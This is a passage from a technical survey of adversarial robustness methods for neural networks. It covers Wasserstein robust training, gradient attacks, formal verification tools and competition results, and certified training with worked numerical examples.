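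WRM also gave the most stable network. At a given penalty, the average squared distance that an adversary chose to move an input differed by orders of magnitude between the methods, and it was lowest for WRM at almost every penalty. Small gradients can be a sign of masking, but there are two reasons to doubt that here. First, the projected gradient attack uses only the direction of the gradient, so a small gradient does not slow the attack unless the gradient rounds to zero. Second, when the researchers lowered the penalty until the WRM network misclassified an 8 as a 3, the altered image looked like a 3. The networks from the two iterative rivals classified their own altered versions as a 2 and a 0.

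### Larger attacks

WRM's advantage over competing Euclidean methods became less clear when the penalty in training was halved, which made the adversary stronger. Lowering the penalty further brought diminishing gains against a fixed attack, as expected when the inner search starts to fail to find the maximum.

In a second comparison, the other methods used the maximum norm for training, as most of the literature does, while WRM kept its squared Euclidean cost. With a small training budget, WRM matched the others. With a large one, it did better on unaltered images and against attacks too small to see, in both norms, but worse against large attacks, most clearly in the maximum norm.

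The experiment's design partly explains this result. The rivals' perturbations were limited to the average maximum norm of WRM's own perturbations. A Euclidean adversary concentrates its changes on a few influential pixels, so this limit was relatively high, and the rivals could change every pixel by that much. They therefore trained against a much larger perturbation than WRM did, and they did so in the maximum norm, which was also used in the test they won most clearly. The result still matters in practice, because someone who expects large maximum-norm attacks can train that way, whereas the surrogate's guarantee does not cover the squared maximum norm.

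Later tests by others were less favourable to WRM. Bui and colleagues tried it alongside modern adversarial training and report that it "did not seem to obtain reasonable performance". They also cite MNIST experiments by Staib and Jegelka (2017) in which WRM was less robust than projected gradient training. But the standard MNIST test lets each of the 784 pixels change by up to 0.3, so a perturbation can have a Euclidean norm of 8.4, while an average digit has a norm of 9.2. Sinha and colleagues make claims only for much smaller perturbations.

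Experiments on MNIST can show that a method with a partial guarantee isn't necessarily weaker in practice than methods without one, at least against small attacks. They are too limited to determine which method is best for photographs, because the digits are almost black and white and a small network classifies 99% of them correctly. The 2017 attacks also used only 15 steps, while later tests use 50 to 200 and add AutoAttack.

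### Balancing a pole

The third experiment tested control instead of classification. In the cart-pole task, a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and an episode ends after 400 time steps or when the pole falls too far or the cart strays too far. The program learns a table that estimates the long-term reward of each push in each situation. The table divides the pole's angle into 30 levels and its speed of rotation into 15. In the robust version, an adversary shifts each new state towards one with lower reward and incurs a penalty for the distance.

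After training, Sinha and colleagues doubled or halved the pole's mass and length, and multiplied or divided gravity by five. The table gives the average number of steps over 1,000 trials.

| Environment | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavy pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Short pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Strong gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

In the three easier environments, both programs reached 400 steps every time. In the harder ones, the gains are large compared with the standard errors, which are below 5 steps. Unlike the MNIST results, these gains show that robustness to one kind of change carried over to another, because the adversary in training shifted the state of the pole but never changed its mass or gravity. The robust program also learned faster in the original environment, perhaps because the adversary pushed it into situations that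 it would otherwise have explored late. The experiment didn't include another robust method, since a fixed limit matching WRM's was hard to define here, so it doesn't show whether the penalty did better than a limit would have.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues made that comparison in 2026 on a version of the task with neural networks and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The adversary changed the pole's mass and length directly. In the original environment, the ordinary policy lasted 186 steps, the policy trained with a penalty and plain gradient ascent lasted 342, and the one trained with a fixed limit lasted 345. With a heavy pole, the figures were 179, 279 and 286. Using a penalty instead of a limit made almost no difference, but a better search did. Policies trained using maps built from convex networks lasted 829 steps in the original environment and 725 with the heavy pole.

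### Adversarial training as a Wasserstein problem

The close results for a penalty and a limit are less surprising because a limit is a kind of penalty, one that becomes infinite beyond the distance $\varepsilon$. Bui and colleagues use this to make standard adversarial training a special case of the Wasserstein problem. Their transport cost equals the distance moved up to $\varepsilon$ and is infinite beyond it. The weight on this cost can fall towards zero, and in the limit moves within $\varepsilon$ carry no penalty.

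Several popular variants of adversarial training do not fit the original surrogate, because their loss compares the altered image with the unaltered one. TRADES, for instance, adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered image to a measure of how much the predicted probabilities change under perturbation. Bui and colleagues handle this by giving each example two copies of its input. The adversary incurs a penalty for moving one copy, and the penalty for moving the other or changing the label is infinite. The loss can then depend on both copies, which brings TRADES and a related method, MART, into the same framework.

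The framework also suggests a new algorithm that gives distance beyond $\varepsilon$ a large weight instead of an infinite one. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each unit of distance beyond the limit of $8/255$ counts about 64 times as much as a unit within it. WRM fixes the penalty on the adversary's moves in advance, but this algorithm adjusts it during training. It lowers the penalty when the average weighted distance in a batch is below $\varepsilon$ and raises it when the average is above. Because the algorithm controls the average rather than each example's distance, an image near the decision boundary can move further than one for which a long move gains the adversary nothing.

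On CIFAR-10 the gains were consistent but small. With a WideResNet-34-10 and the full test set, accuracy under AutoAttack at $8/255$ rose from 52.1% to 53.0% for projected gradient training and from 53.8% to 54.5% for TRADES. Part of the effect comes from slightly larger perturbations. By the end of training, 78% of the pixels had changed by slightly more than the limit, and the largest change to an image averaged 0.034 instead of 0.031. But ordinary projected gradient training with a limit of 0.034 gained only 0.75 percentage points on average over six attack strengths, while the soft limit gained 3.1.

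On MNIST the reported gains are large. Under attacks at distance 0.375, networks trained at 0.3 had 79% accuracy with the soft limit and 7% without it. These figures come from projected gradient attacks alone. Bui and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at 0.3, and the soft-limit network's accuracy fell to 90%, from 94% under projected gradient attacks. Some of the apparent robustness at larger distances may therefore appear only because the projected gradient attacks were too weak.

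None of this restores the surrogate's guarantee. In a small test problem, the learned penalty went to zero whatever its starting value, far from the high values that make the inner maximisation concave. Bui and colleagues adopted the Wasserstein duality from the theory behind WRM, but not WRM's certificate.

### Gradient attacks with an average budget

Bai and colleagues start from the attack instead. For a small radius $\delta$ at Wasserstein order 2, the worst-case average loss rises by about $\delta$ times the root mean square of the gradient lengths, the same estimate that appears in gradient certificates. The adversary achieves this rise by moving each image along its gradient, by a distance proportional to the gradient's length. For example, if two images have gradients of length 0.3 and 0.1 and the radius is 0.5, the adversary moves the first by 0.67 and the second by 0.22. The mean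 squared distance is then 0.25, the square of the radius and the maximum allowed.

At infinite order, every image moves by the same distance, and the formula becomes the fast gradient method. Repeating it in small steps with a projection gives the projected gradient attack. Both methods are therefore special cases of one attack that works at any order above 1.

Cross-entropy turns out to be a poor guide for this attack, because its gradient is largest on images that the network already gets wrong. Bai and colleagues use a loss that is zero on those images, so that the budget goes to the others. On the RobustBench networks, with a radius of $8/255$ in the maximum norm, this made a great difference:

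| Budget of $8/255$ applies to | Attack | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| each image separately | AutoAttack | 57.7% |
| the average, at order 2 | gradient attack on cross-entropy | 61.3% |
| the average, at order 2 | gradient attack on AutoAttack's score ratio | 79.0% |
| the average, at order 2 | the same ratio, set to zero for errors | 45.5% |

An adversary with an average budget can do everything that one with a limit on each image can do, so the true accuracy in the last three rows is at most 57.7%. The second and third rows exceed this bound, which proves that the attack failed there. It overstated accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in the worse case, and there is usually no such bound to check against.

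Bai and colleagues also estimate robust accuracy without searching for adversarial examples. Each new error raises the average loss by roughly the difference between the typical loss on wrong and right answers, so the predicted rise in loss limits the number of new errors. This takes half a second for 100 images on a ResNet-18, compared with 175 seconds for AutoAttack. The estimate is a true lower bound only in the limit of very small perturbations, and at $8/255$ it was higher than the measured accuracy for some networks.

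### The 2026 comparison on photographs

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran the fullest test so far of penalised training on photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs, then for another 50 with each robust method. The penalty was 30, and the method with a fixed limit used a Euclidean distance of 0.5, the same limit as the attacks in the test.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Projected gradient attack | AutoAttack | Running time |
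|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 14.8% | 0.2% | not given |
| Fixed limit | 90.1% | 53.4% | 50.3% | 659 s |
| Penalised, one search per image | 90.1% | 52.4% | 48.9% | 1,320 s |
| Multi-start ascent | 91.4% | 55.3% | 54.5% | 3,612 s |
| Convex-potential map | 91.4% | 58.1% | 57.7% | 4,037 s |
| Unconstrained network map | 89.5% | 50.3% | 44.3% | 11,051 s |
| Sinkhorn sampling | 90.0% | 53.1% | 49.6% | 6,241 s |
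| Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao sampling | 91.0% | 53.3% | 50.4% | 6,396 s |

The two sampling methods soften the worst case by adding randomness to the adversary's moves. The paper calls the running times per-epoch times in one place and training times in another, but their ratios are the same either way.

The third row shows WRM's algorithm with a penalty far too low for its guarantee to hold. It was slower than training with a fixed limit and slightly less robust. Plain penalised training therefore has no advantage for someone who wants measured robustness at this distance and doesn't need a proof. The convex-potential map improved robustness by 7.4 percentage points over the fixed limit, but took six times as long to run.

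Accuracy with the surrogate loss also fell by only 0.4 points when AutoAttack replaced the projected gradient attack, compared with 3.6 points for plain penalised training. The paper says this agreement between the attacks "certifies" that the gain is genuine. The agreement is good evidence against masked gradients, but two attacks can miss the same perturbation, and none of the figures in the table is a certificate.

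There is reason to treat the ranking with caution, because all the accuracies are low for this test. RobustBench lists a network of about the same size, trained by Rice, Wong and Kolter in 2020 with ordinary projected gradient training, that reaches 67.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at this distance, ten points more than the best method in the table. The paper does not aim for record results, and its methods could be combined with better training recipes, but it is unclear whether their advantage would persist with a stronger baseline.

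The penalty weight of 30 is also high for training against attacks of the size used in the test. Moving an image by 0.5 incurs a penalty of $30 \times 0.25 = 7.5$, so the adversary does this only if it raises the loss by more than 7.5, which would mean reducing the probability of the correct class below 0.0006. The penalised adversary therefore moved most images much less than the test attacks could, whereas the fixed-limit method trained at exactly the test distance. This may be why plain penalised training did worse, and it makes the result for convex-potential maps harder to explain by the strength of their adversary alone.

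Robustness to attacks did not always help with natural changes. On two newer sets of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, ordinary training did best, with 87.1% and 83.1%, while the convex-potential map reached 82.6% and 80.1%. On images with added noise, blur and simulated weather, multi-start ascent averaged 83.2%, the convex-potential map 82.8%, ordinary training 81.9% and plain penalised training 79.2%.

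The networks in all these experiments are small by current standards. Sinha and colleagues used a network with a few convolutional layers. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and the WideResNet-34-10 that Bui and colleagues trained with a learned penalty has about 46 million. At these two larger sizes, the penalty only shaped the attack, and nobody computed a certificate from it.

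## Formal verification: exact answers and what they cost

A formal verifier takes a trained network, one input $x_0$ and a distance $\varepsilon$, and tries to settle whether any perturbation within that distance changes the prediction. Let $f_j(x)$ be the score of the predicted class minus the score of another class $j$. The prediction is robust if

$$\min_{\|x - x_0\| \le \varepsilon}\; \min_j\; f_j(x) > 0.$$

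Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that only the sign of this minimum matters. A verifier can therefore stop as soon as it finds a lower bound above zero or an input with a negative score difference.

### Sound and complete methods

A verifier may return "robust", "not robust" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every input it labels "robust" is in fact robust, and complete if it labels every robust input "robust".

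Soundness and completeness are each easy to get alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A gradient attack that returns "robust" whenever it finds no adversarial example is complete, because a robust input has none, but it is not sound. The slope and curvature certificates are sound but incomplete, since they fail to prove robustness for many robust inputs. The computationally demanding methods are those designed to be both sound and complete.

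### Two units by hand

Once we fix which ReLUs are on (passing their input through) and which are off (returning zero), the network is linear in $x$, and we can quickly find the lowest score difference with a linear program. Some units stay on, or stay off, throughout the perturbation set, but each of the others can double the number of cases, so 10 of them give up to 1,024 cases and 300 give up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

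Take a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and two classes:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad f = 2.5 - h_1 - h_2.$$

At $x_0 = (0, 0)$ the score difference $f$ is 2.5. If the adversary can change each input by up to 1, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ can each lie anywhere between $-2$ and 2, so both units are undecided and there are four cases.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score difference | Lowest value |
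|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | $2.5$ | 2.5 |
| on | off | $2.5 - x_1 - x_2$ | 0.5 |
| off | on | $2.5 - x_1 + x_2$ | 0.5 |
| on | on | $2.5 - 2x_1$ | 0.5 |

No case goes below 0.5, so the prediction is robust. The bound is also exact, because $f$ equals 0.5 at $(1, 0)$.

Interval arithmetic avoids the case analysis by bounding each unit separately. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ are at most 2, so $f$ is at least $-1.5$. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because $f$ could equal $-1.5$ only if both units reached 2 at the same input, and $h_1$ reaches 2 only at $(1, 1)$ and $h_2$ only at $(1, -1)$.

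### NP-completeness, and what it leaves open

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed adversarial example is easy, since one only has to run the network on it. To show that finding one can be hard, they turned logical formulas into networks. A clause such as "$a$ or $b$ or $c$" becomes

$$1 - \max(0,\, 1 - a - b - c),$$

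which is 1 if at least one variable is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. Adding up the clauses gives a network whose output equals the number of clauses exactly when the whole formula is true. The inputs also have to be 0 or 1 and nothing in between. One can enforce this by requiring $x - \max(0, 2x - 1)$ to be zero. The condition that Katz and colleagues print for this step also admits $x = 0.5$, but the theorem stands, and Sälzer and Lange published a repaired proof in 2021.

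This is a worst-case result, and trained networks can be much easier. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that after they split about 10% of the units, the resulting bounds determined all the others.

Even networks built from formulas are not always hard to verify at moderate size. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools solved all 100 such networks, which were made from random formulas with up to 100 variables.

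### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", to avoid splitting wherever possible. It extends the simplex algorithm, the standard solver for linear programs, by treating the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables that may temporarily not match. The algorithm repeatedly picks a variable that is outside its limits, or a ReLU whose variables don't match, and repairs it. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after several repairs have failed.

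A small example from the paper also has two ReLUs. The input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, one unit receives $x$, the other receives $-x$, and the output is their sum. The task is to determine whether the output can be at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero and raises the output to 0.5. It then raises the first unit's output to match, then that unit's input, then $x$, and finally lowers the second unit's input to $-0.5$. All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found a solution, $x = 0.5$, without any splits.

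The main test was a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers, take the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft and recommend a turn or no turn. Together they need less than 3 megabytes of memory and could replace a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes. The usual evidence of safety had been simulated encounters, which can't rule out a bad recommendation between the tested points.

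Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One was that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead under certain conditions. Proving a property of this kind on 42 networks took an average of 11 minutes per network. Another property, about distant and slow intruders, took an average of 2.7 hours per network on 41 networks and timed out on the other four. A proof about one network took 50 hours, and one property timed out altogether. The search found a violation of another property after 11 hours, which confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations.

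The general-purpose solvers available at the time did much worse than Reluplex. On eight easier questions with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, two other solvers solved two each, and another two solved none.

Proving robustness around a single input takes much longer at larger distances, because a larger perturbation set leaves more units undecided. At one of the five points tested, the proof took 6 seconds for a maximum-norm distance of 0.01, 22 minutes for 0.05 and four hours for 0.1.

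### Mixed-integer programming

A second approach hands the cases to a general optimiser. If $z$ is the input of a ReLU, $h$ its output, and $z$ is known to lie between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, one adds a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1 and requires

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - a).$$

These conditions force $h = z$ when $a = 1$ and $h = 0$ when $a = 0$. Everything is linear except the requirement that $a$ be an integer, so verification becomes a mixed-integer linear program, for which industry has developed solvers over decades.

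How well this works depends on the limits $l$ and $u$. If a quick preliminary calculation shows that $z$ is always positive or always negative, the unit needs no whole-number variable. Szász and colleagues cite *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) among the methods that shrink the program this way before solving it. They also warn that the solvers may use numerical shortcuts that break soundness.

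### Branch and bound with linear bounds

If $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the four conditions above no longer describe the ReLU exactly. They only keep $h$ below the straight line that joins the ReLU's values at $l$ and $u$:

$$h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

In the two-unit network this gives $h_1 \le (x_1 + x_2 + 2)/2$ and $h_2 \le (x_1 - x_2 + 2)/2$. Adding these bounds cancels $x_2$, so $h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + 2 \le 3$ and $f \ge -0.5$. This lower bound on $f$ is 1 higher than the one from interval arithmetic because the linear bounds preserve both units' dependence on the same inputs, but it is still negative and so does not prove robustness.

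Branch and bound alternates between such bounds and splits:

1. Bound the whole problem. The result is $-0.5$, so split unit 1.
2. Suppose unit 1 is off. Then $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 \le 2$, so $f \ge 0.5$. This branch is finished, although unit 2 is still undecided.
3. Suppose unit 1 is on. Then $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ exactly, but the line for $h_2$ still allows a sum of 3, so the bound stays at $-0.5$. Split unit 2.
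4. Both remaining cases are linear, and both give $f \ge 0.5$.

The search needed only three branches instead of four. In a large network the saving can be far greater, because closing a branch early removes every combination of the units below it. If a branch contains a true adversarial example, the search can stop and return it.

Looser methods certify shorter distances. This network's prediction is safe as long as each input changes by less than 1.25. Branch and bound proves this for the whole range, the linear bounds alone prove it only up to 0.83, and interval arithmetic proves it only up to 0.625.

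The verifier α,β-CROWN, which has won the last two competitions, works along these lines. It passes linear bounds backwards through the network on a graphics processor, which lets it handle many branches at once. Each ReLU also needs a line below it, whose slope can be chosen freely. The α in the name refers to these slopes, which the tool adjusts by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound. The β are multipliers that enforce the conditions created by splits, such as $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, just as a penalty replaced a constraint in the surrogate. The tool also adds cutting planes, which are linear conditions that rule out impossible combinations of units, and it switches to mixed-integer programming on smaller networks.

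### What verifiers can do in 2026

The regular track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 questions, each with a network, a property to check and a time limit. Many were about robustness around one input, and others were about the safety of controllers or errors in predicted quantities. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 questions (94%). Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second, solving 3,108 with no wrong answers.

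| Networks | Parameters | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Filters for chatbot questions | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Power-grid prediction | 4,000 to 680,000 | 600 s | 68 of 69 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
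| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 of 18 |

The aircraft row shows nine years of progress. It covers the same ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked, including the one Reluplex failed to settle. α,β-CROWN settled most of the questions in under three seconds, excluding start-up time. Some of the gain comes from better hardware.

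The overall share of 94% depends partly on the choice of questions, because the participants propose them and vote on which ones count. Almost a third of the questions concern the tiny chatbot filters. But for the two image sets with residual networks, the proposers removed images that simple linear bounds can verify, so α,β-CROWN would have solved a larger share without this selection. The 2025 results are not directly comparable, because that competition had 16 sets of problems instead of 24. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, credit α,β-CROWN with 2,575 solved questions.

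A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger of the two transformers, but some of its questions allow changes to only a single pixel, which leaves few units undecided. Hard questions can also remain unanswered after much longer searches. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 questions, even though the networks were trained to be easy to verify.

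The SuperSimple entry shows how much splitting contributes. It runs a gradient attack, computes linear bounds once without splitting, and then stops. It found 1,007 violations, almost as many as α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Part of the gap is because SuperSimple entered fewer sets of problems.

Verifiers are no longer limited to ReLUs. α,β-CROWN can bound sigmoid and tanh units, trigonometric functions and the attention layers of transformers, and the power-grid networks combine several of these. But a smooth unit can't be split into two linear cases as a ReLU can. Each halving of its input range shrinks the gap between its upper and lower linear bounds to about a quarter, without ever closing it. A verifier will eventually prove a property that holds by a clear margin, but it may never resolve a near-tie. Complete verification therefore suits ReLU networks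 best, and the surrogate's guarantee excludes those networks.

The transformers in the table were also much simpler than those in everyday use. They had two or three layers and classified about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the allowed changes were only $1/255$ per pixel.

### When a proof is wrong

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. On most competition questions nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. For example, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. But the people who proposed these questions had removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems, so its reported proofs are weak evidence of robustness.

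*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks with known counterexamples that standard attacks fail to find. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these networks has made a mistake. The benchmark uncovered bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. In the 2026 competition, which deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and awarded 10 for a right one, the judges counted one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs.

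Rounding causes a subtler failure in formal verification, as it does for slope-based certificates, because even the order of addition can change a rounded result. With rounding downwards in double precision, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, but $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks that detect which machine they run on and malfunction only on a particular one. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the actual outputs of these networks. The effect also occurs unintentionally, as in the 2025 competition, where some counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another.

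A proof of robustness covers the mathematical network, and someone who trusts the supplier of the weights can usually treat the deployed network as identical. If the supplier may be hostile, the proof must also cover the deployed arithmetic, and Szász and colleagues know of no method that does this when the order of operations varies.

### Verification and the surrogate compared

| | Complete verification | Robust surrogate |
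|---|---|---|
| Subject of the proof | one input at a time | average loss over a distribution |
| Limit on the adversary | fixed distance for every input | average transport cost |
| Networks covered | any trained network that the tool supports | smooth networks with a known $L$ below $2\gamma$ |
| Time per input | under a second to many minutes, sometimes without a result | about 15 gradient steps |

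The first two differences are smaller than they look, because verified distances also limit an adversary with an average budget. Suppose a share $v$ of the test images are correctly classified and verified at Euclidean distance $r$. The adversary may get the other images wrong for free, but each verified image costs at least $r^2$. With an average budget of $\rho$, the error rate on the test set is therefore at most

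$$1 - v + \frac{\rho}{r^2}.$$

If 95% of the images are verified at distance 0.5 and $\rho = 0.01$, the bound is 9%. It does not use the cross-entropy, so confident mistakes and correct answers given with low confidence do not loosen it.

The other two differences are harder to remove. Unlike the surrogate, a verifier needs no bound on curvature and can examine a network that someone else trained for another purpose. However, the surrogate's search always finishes quickly when the bound is valid and the penalty is high enough, while a verifier may reach its time limit on the inputs that matter most, those near a decision boundary.

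Collision avoidance needs the stronger answer because one wrong recommendation can kill people, and an average over encounters can hide it. Such networks also suit verification well because they are small, have few inputs, and need checking only once before use. Controllers that must keep a machine stable are similar, and α,β-CROWN solved all 80 questions of that kind in the competition. The stronger answer also matters wherever an attacker chooses the input, as with a malware filter, since the attacker needs only one that gets through. A bound on the average may be enough for a service that sorts millions of photographs and can tolerate some mistakes, if the bound is tight enough to be useful.

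## Training on a provable upper bound

Complete verifiers often get nowhere on networks that nobody trained with verification in mind. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained image classifiers on attacks and then gave a verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image. It proved none of the first ten images robust, although the CIFAR-10 network still had 72% accuracy under strong attacks at a distance of $2/255$. Certified training produces networks that are easier to verify. It keeps the fixed limit $\varepsilon$ of adversarial training, almost always in the maximum norm, but replaces the worst-case loss with an upper bound $\bar\ell$ that a computer can calculate quickly:

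$$\min_\theta \; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \bar\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i), \qquad \bar\ell(\theta; x, y) \;\ge\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y).$$

The robust surrogate penalizes the distance the adversary moves an input, strongly enough that gradient ascent can solve the adversary's problem exactly. Certified training keeps the original problem and accepts an approximate answer, which may overestimate the worst-case loss but never underestimate it. It therefore doesn't need smooth units or a bound on curvature, and its guarantee applies to individual predictions.

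Training on attacks and training on an upper bound both use an inexact estimate of the worst-case loss, but the error does more harm when training on attacks. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) explains that an attack underestimates the loss when it misses the worst perturbation, which draws training towards weights where the attack fails. A loose upper bound overestimates the loss, so training tends to avoid weights where the bound is loose.

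### The convex outer polytope

Two methods of this kind appeared within about three months of WRM. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, consider all the scores a network can produce as the input ranges over the perturbation set. This region has a complicated shape, so they enclose it in a larger convex one by relaxing each undecided ReLU as branch and bound does. If no point in the larger region favours a rival class, no perturbation in the set can change the prediction.

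Finding the lowest score difference in the larger region is a linear program. Solving one for every image and rival class at every training step would take far too long, but any feasible solution of the dual problem gives a valid bound, and Wong and Kolter give a formula for one. Evaluating the formula takes one backward pass, much like an ordinary gradient calculation. Units that are always on pass the signal through, units that are always off block it, and an undecided unit with an input between $l$ and $u$ multiplies it by $u/(u-l)$. In the two-unit network $f = 2.5 - \max(0, x_1+x_2) - \max(0, x_1-x_2)$, with each input between $-1$ and $1$, this factor is $1/2$ for both units, which gives $f \ge -0.5$, the same as the linear bound calculated earlier.

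On MNIST, Wong and Kolter's convolutional network misclassified 1.80% of unaltered test images, and the certificate proved that no attack within a distance of 0.1 could raise its error above 5.82%. A projected gradient attack raised the error to 4.11%, so the true worst-case error was between 4.11% and 5.82%. An ordinarily trained network had 1.07% error on unaltered images and 82% under the same attack.

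Training took five hours, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Most of that time went into computing $l$ and $u$ for every hidden unit, which takes a separate pass for each input pixel and each undecided unit.

Wong and Kolter remark that it is unclear how WRM's Wasserstein guarantee translates to attacks with a fixed limit. For Euclidean attacks, the chain of inequalities between the two adversaries translates it into a bound, but only on the average loss. The 5.82% is a bound on errors, and the perturbations it covers can have a Euclidean norm of up to 2.8.

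The certificate can also detect attacks on new images whose labels are unknown. Suppose an attacker changes a correctly classified image by at most 0.1 and the network then misclassifies it. The altered image cannot get a certificate, because the original is within 0.1 of it and has a different prediction. Rejecting every image without a certificate therefore stops all such attacks, but it also rejects some harmless images.

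### The semidefinite bound

Raghunathan and colleagues bound the slope instead. If each input coordinate can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the score difference can change by at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest sum of absolute gradient entries anywhere in the perturbation set. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, each unit has a slope between 0 and 1, so the gradient is a sum of known weight vectors, each scaled by a number in that range. Finding the largest sum of absolute entries such a gradient can have is a problem over variables that equal $-1$ or 1, and it resembles an NP-hard problem about dividing a graph in two. The standard relaxation replaces each variable with a vector of length 1 and each product of two variables with the inner product of their vectors. The result is a semidefinite program, which is convex.

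The relaxation weakens the guarantee for the two-unit network. The largest gradient sum is 2, which would prove $f \ge 0.5$, but the relaxed value is $1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41$, which proves only $f \ge 0.09$.

| Method | Lower bound on $f$ |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | $-1.5$ |
| Linear relaxation | $-0.5$ |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 0.09 |
| Exact minimum | 0.5 |

Here only the semidefinite relaxation proves the prediction robust without splitting any units, but neither it nor the linear relaxation is tighter on every network. The semidefinite problem depends only on the weights, so one solution per pair of classes works for all images. During training, a dual version only requires finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix.

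On MNIST at 0.1, the trained network had 4.2% error on unaltered images and a certified limit of 35%. Much of the distance to Wong and Kolter's 5.82% comes from the architecture, because the semidefinite method handled only one hidden layer. Raghunathan and colleagues compared the two methods on networks of the same design:

| Network trained on | Error under attack | Semidefinite limit | Linear limit |
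|---|---|---|---|
| the semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| the linear bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each certificate guarantees almost nothing on the network trained for the other, although both networks withstand attacks fairly well. So training makes a network more robust and also shapes its weights so that one particular proof works. A follow-up, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), gave a tighter relaxation for ReLU networks of any depth, which produced meaningful guarantees on three networks trained for other objectives.

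### Interval bound propagation

A much simpler bound soon overtook both. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained networks on bounds computed with plain interval arithmetic. This technique, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit in the network, one layer at a time.

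For example, take a network with two hidden units and two classes, A and B:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - 2x_2), \quad s_A = 2h_1, \quad s_B = h_1 + h_2.$$

The input is $(1, 0.5)$, the correct class is A, and each number may change by 0.1.

1. The inputs have centres 1 and 0.5 and a radius of 0.1.
2. The weights turn the centres into 1.5 and 0. The absolute values of the weights turn the radii into $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$ for both units. Before the ReLUs, the intervals are therefore $[1.2, 1.8]$ and $[-0.3, 0.3]$.
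3. A ReLU never decreases, so it is enough to apply it to the endpoints. This gives $[1.2, 1.8]$ for $h_1$ and $[0, 0.3]$ for $h_2$.
4. The score $s_A$ is at least 2.4 and $s_B$ is at most 2.1, so A wins by at least 0.3.

Gowal and colleagues improve the last step by subtracting the scores before bounding them. Since $s_A - s_B = h_1 - h_2$, A's score exceeds B's by at least $1.2 - 0.3 = 0.9$, so the cross-entropy is at most 0.341. The true worst case is a margin of 1.2 and a loss of 0.263, at the input $(0.9, 0.6)$. As in the earlier two-unit network, the bound is loose because the units reach their extremes at different inputs.

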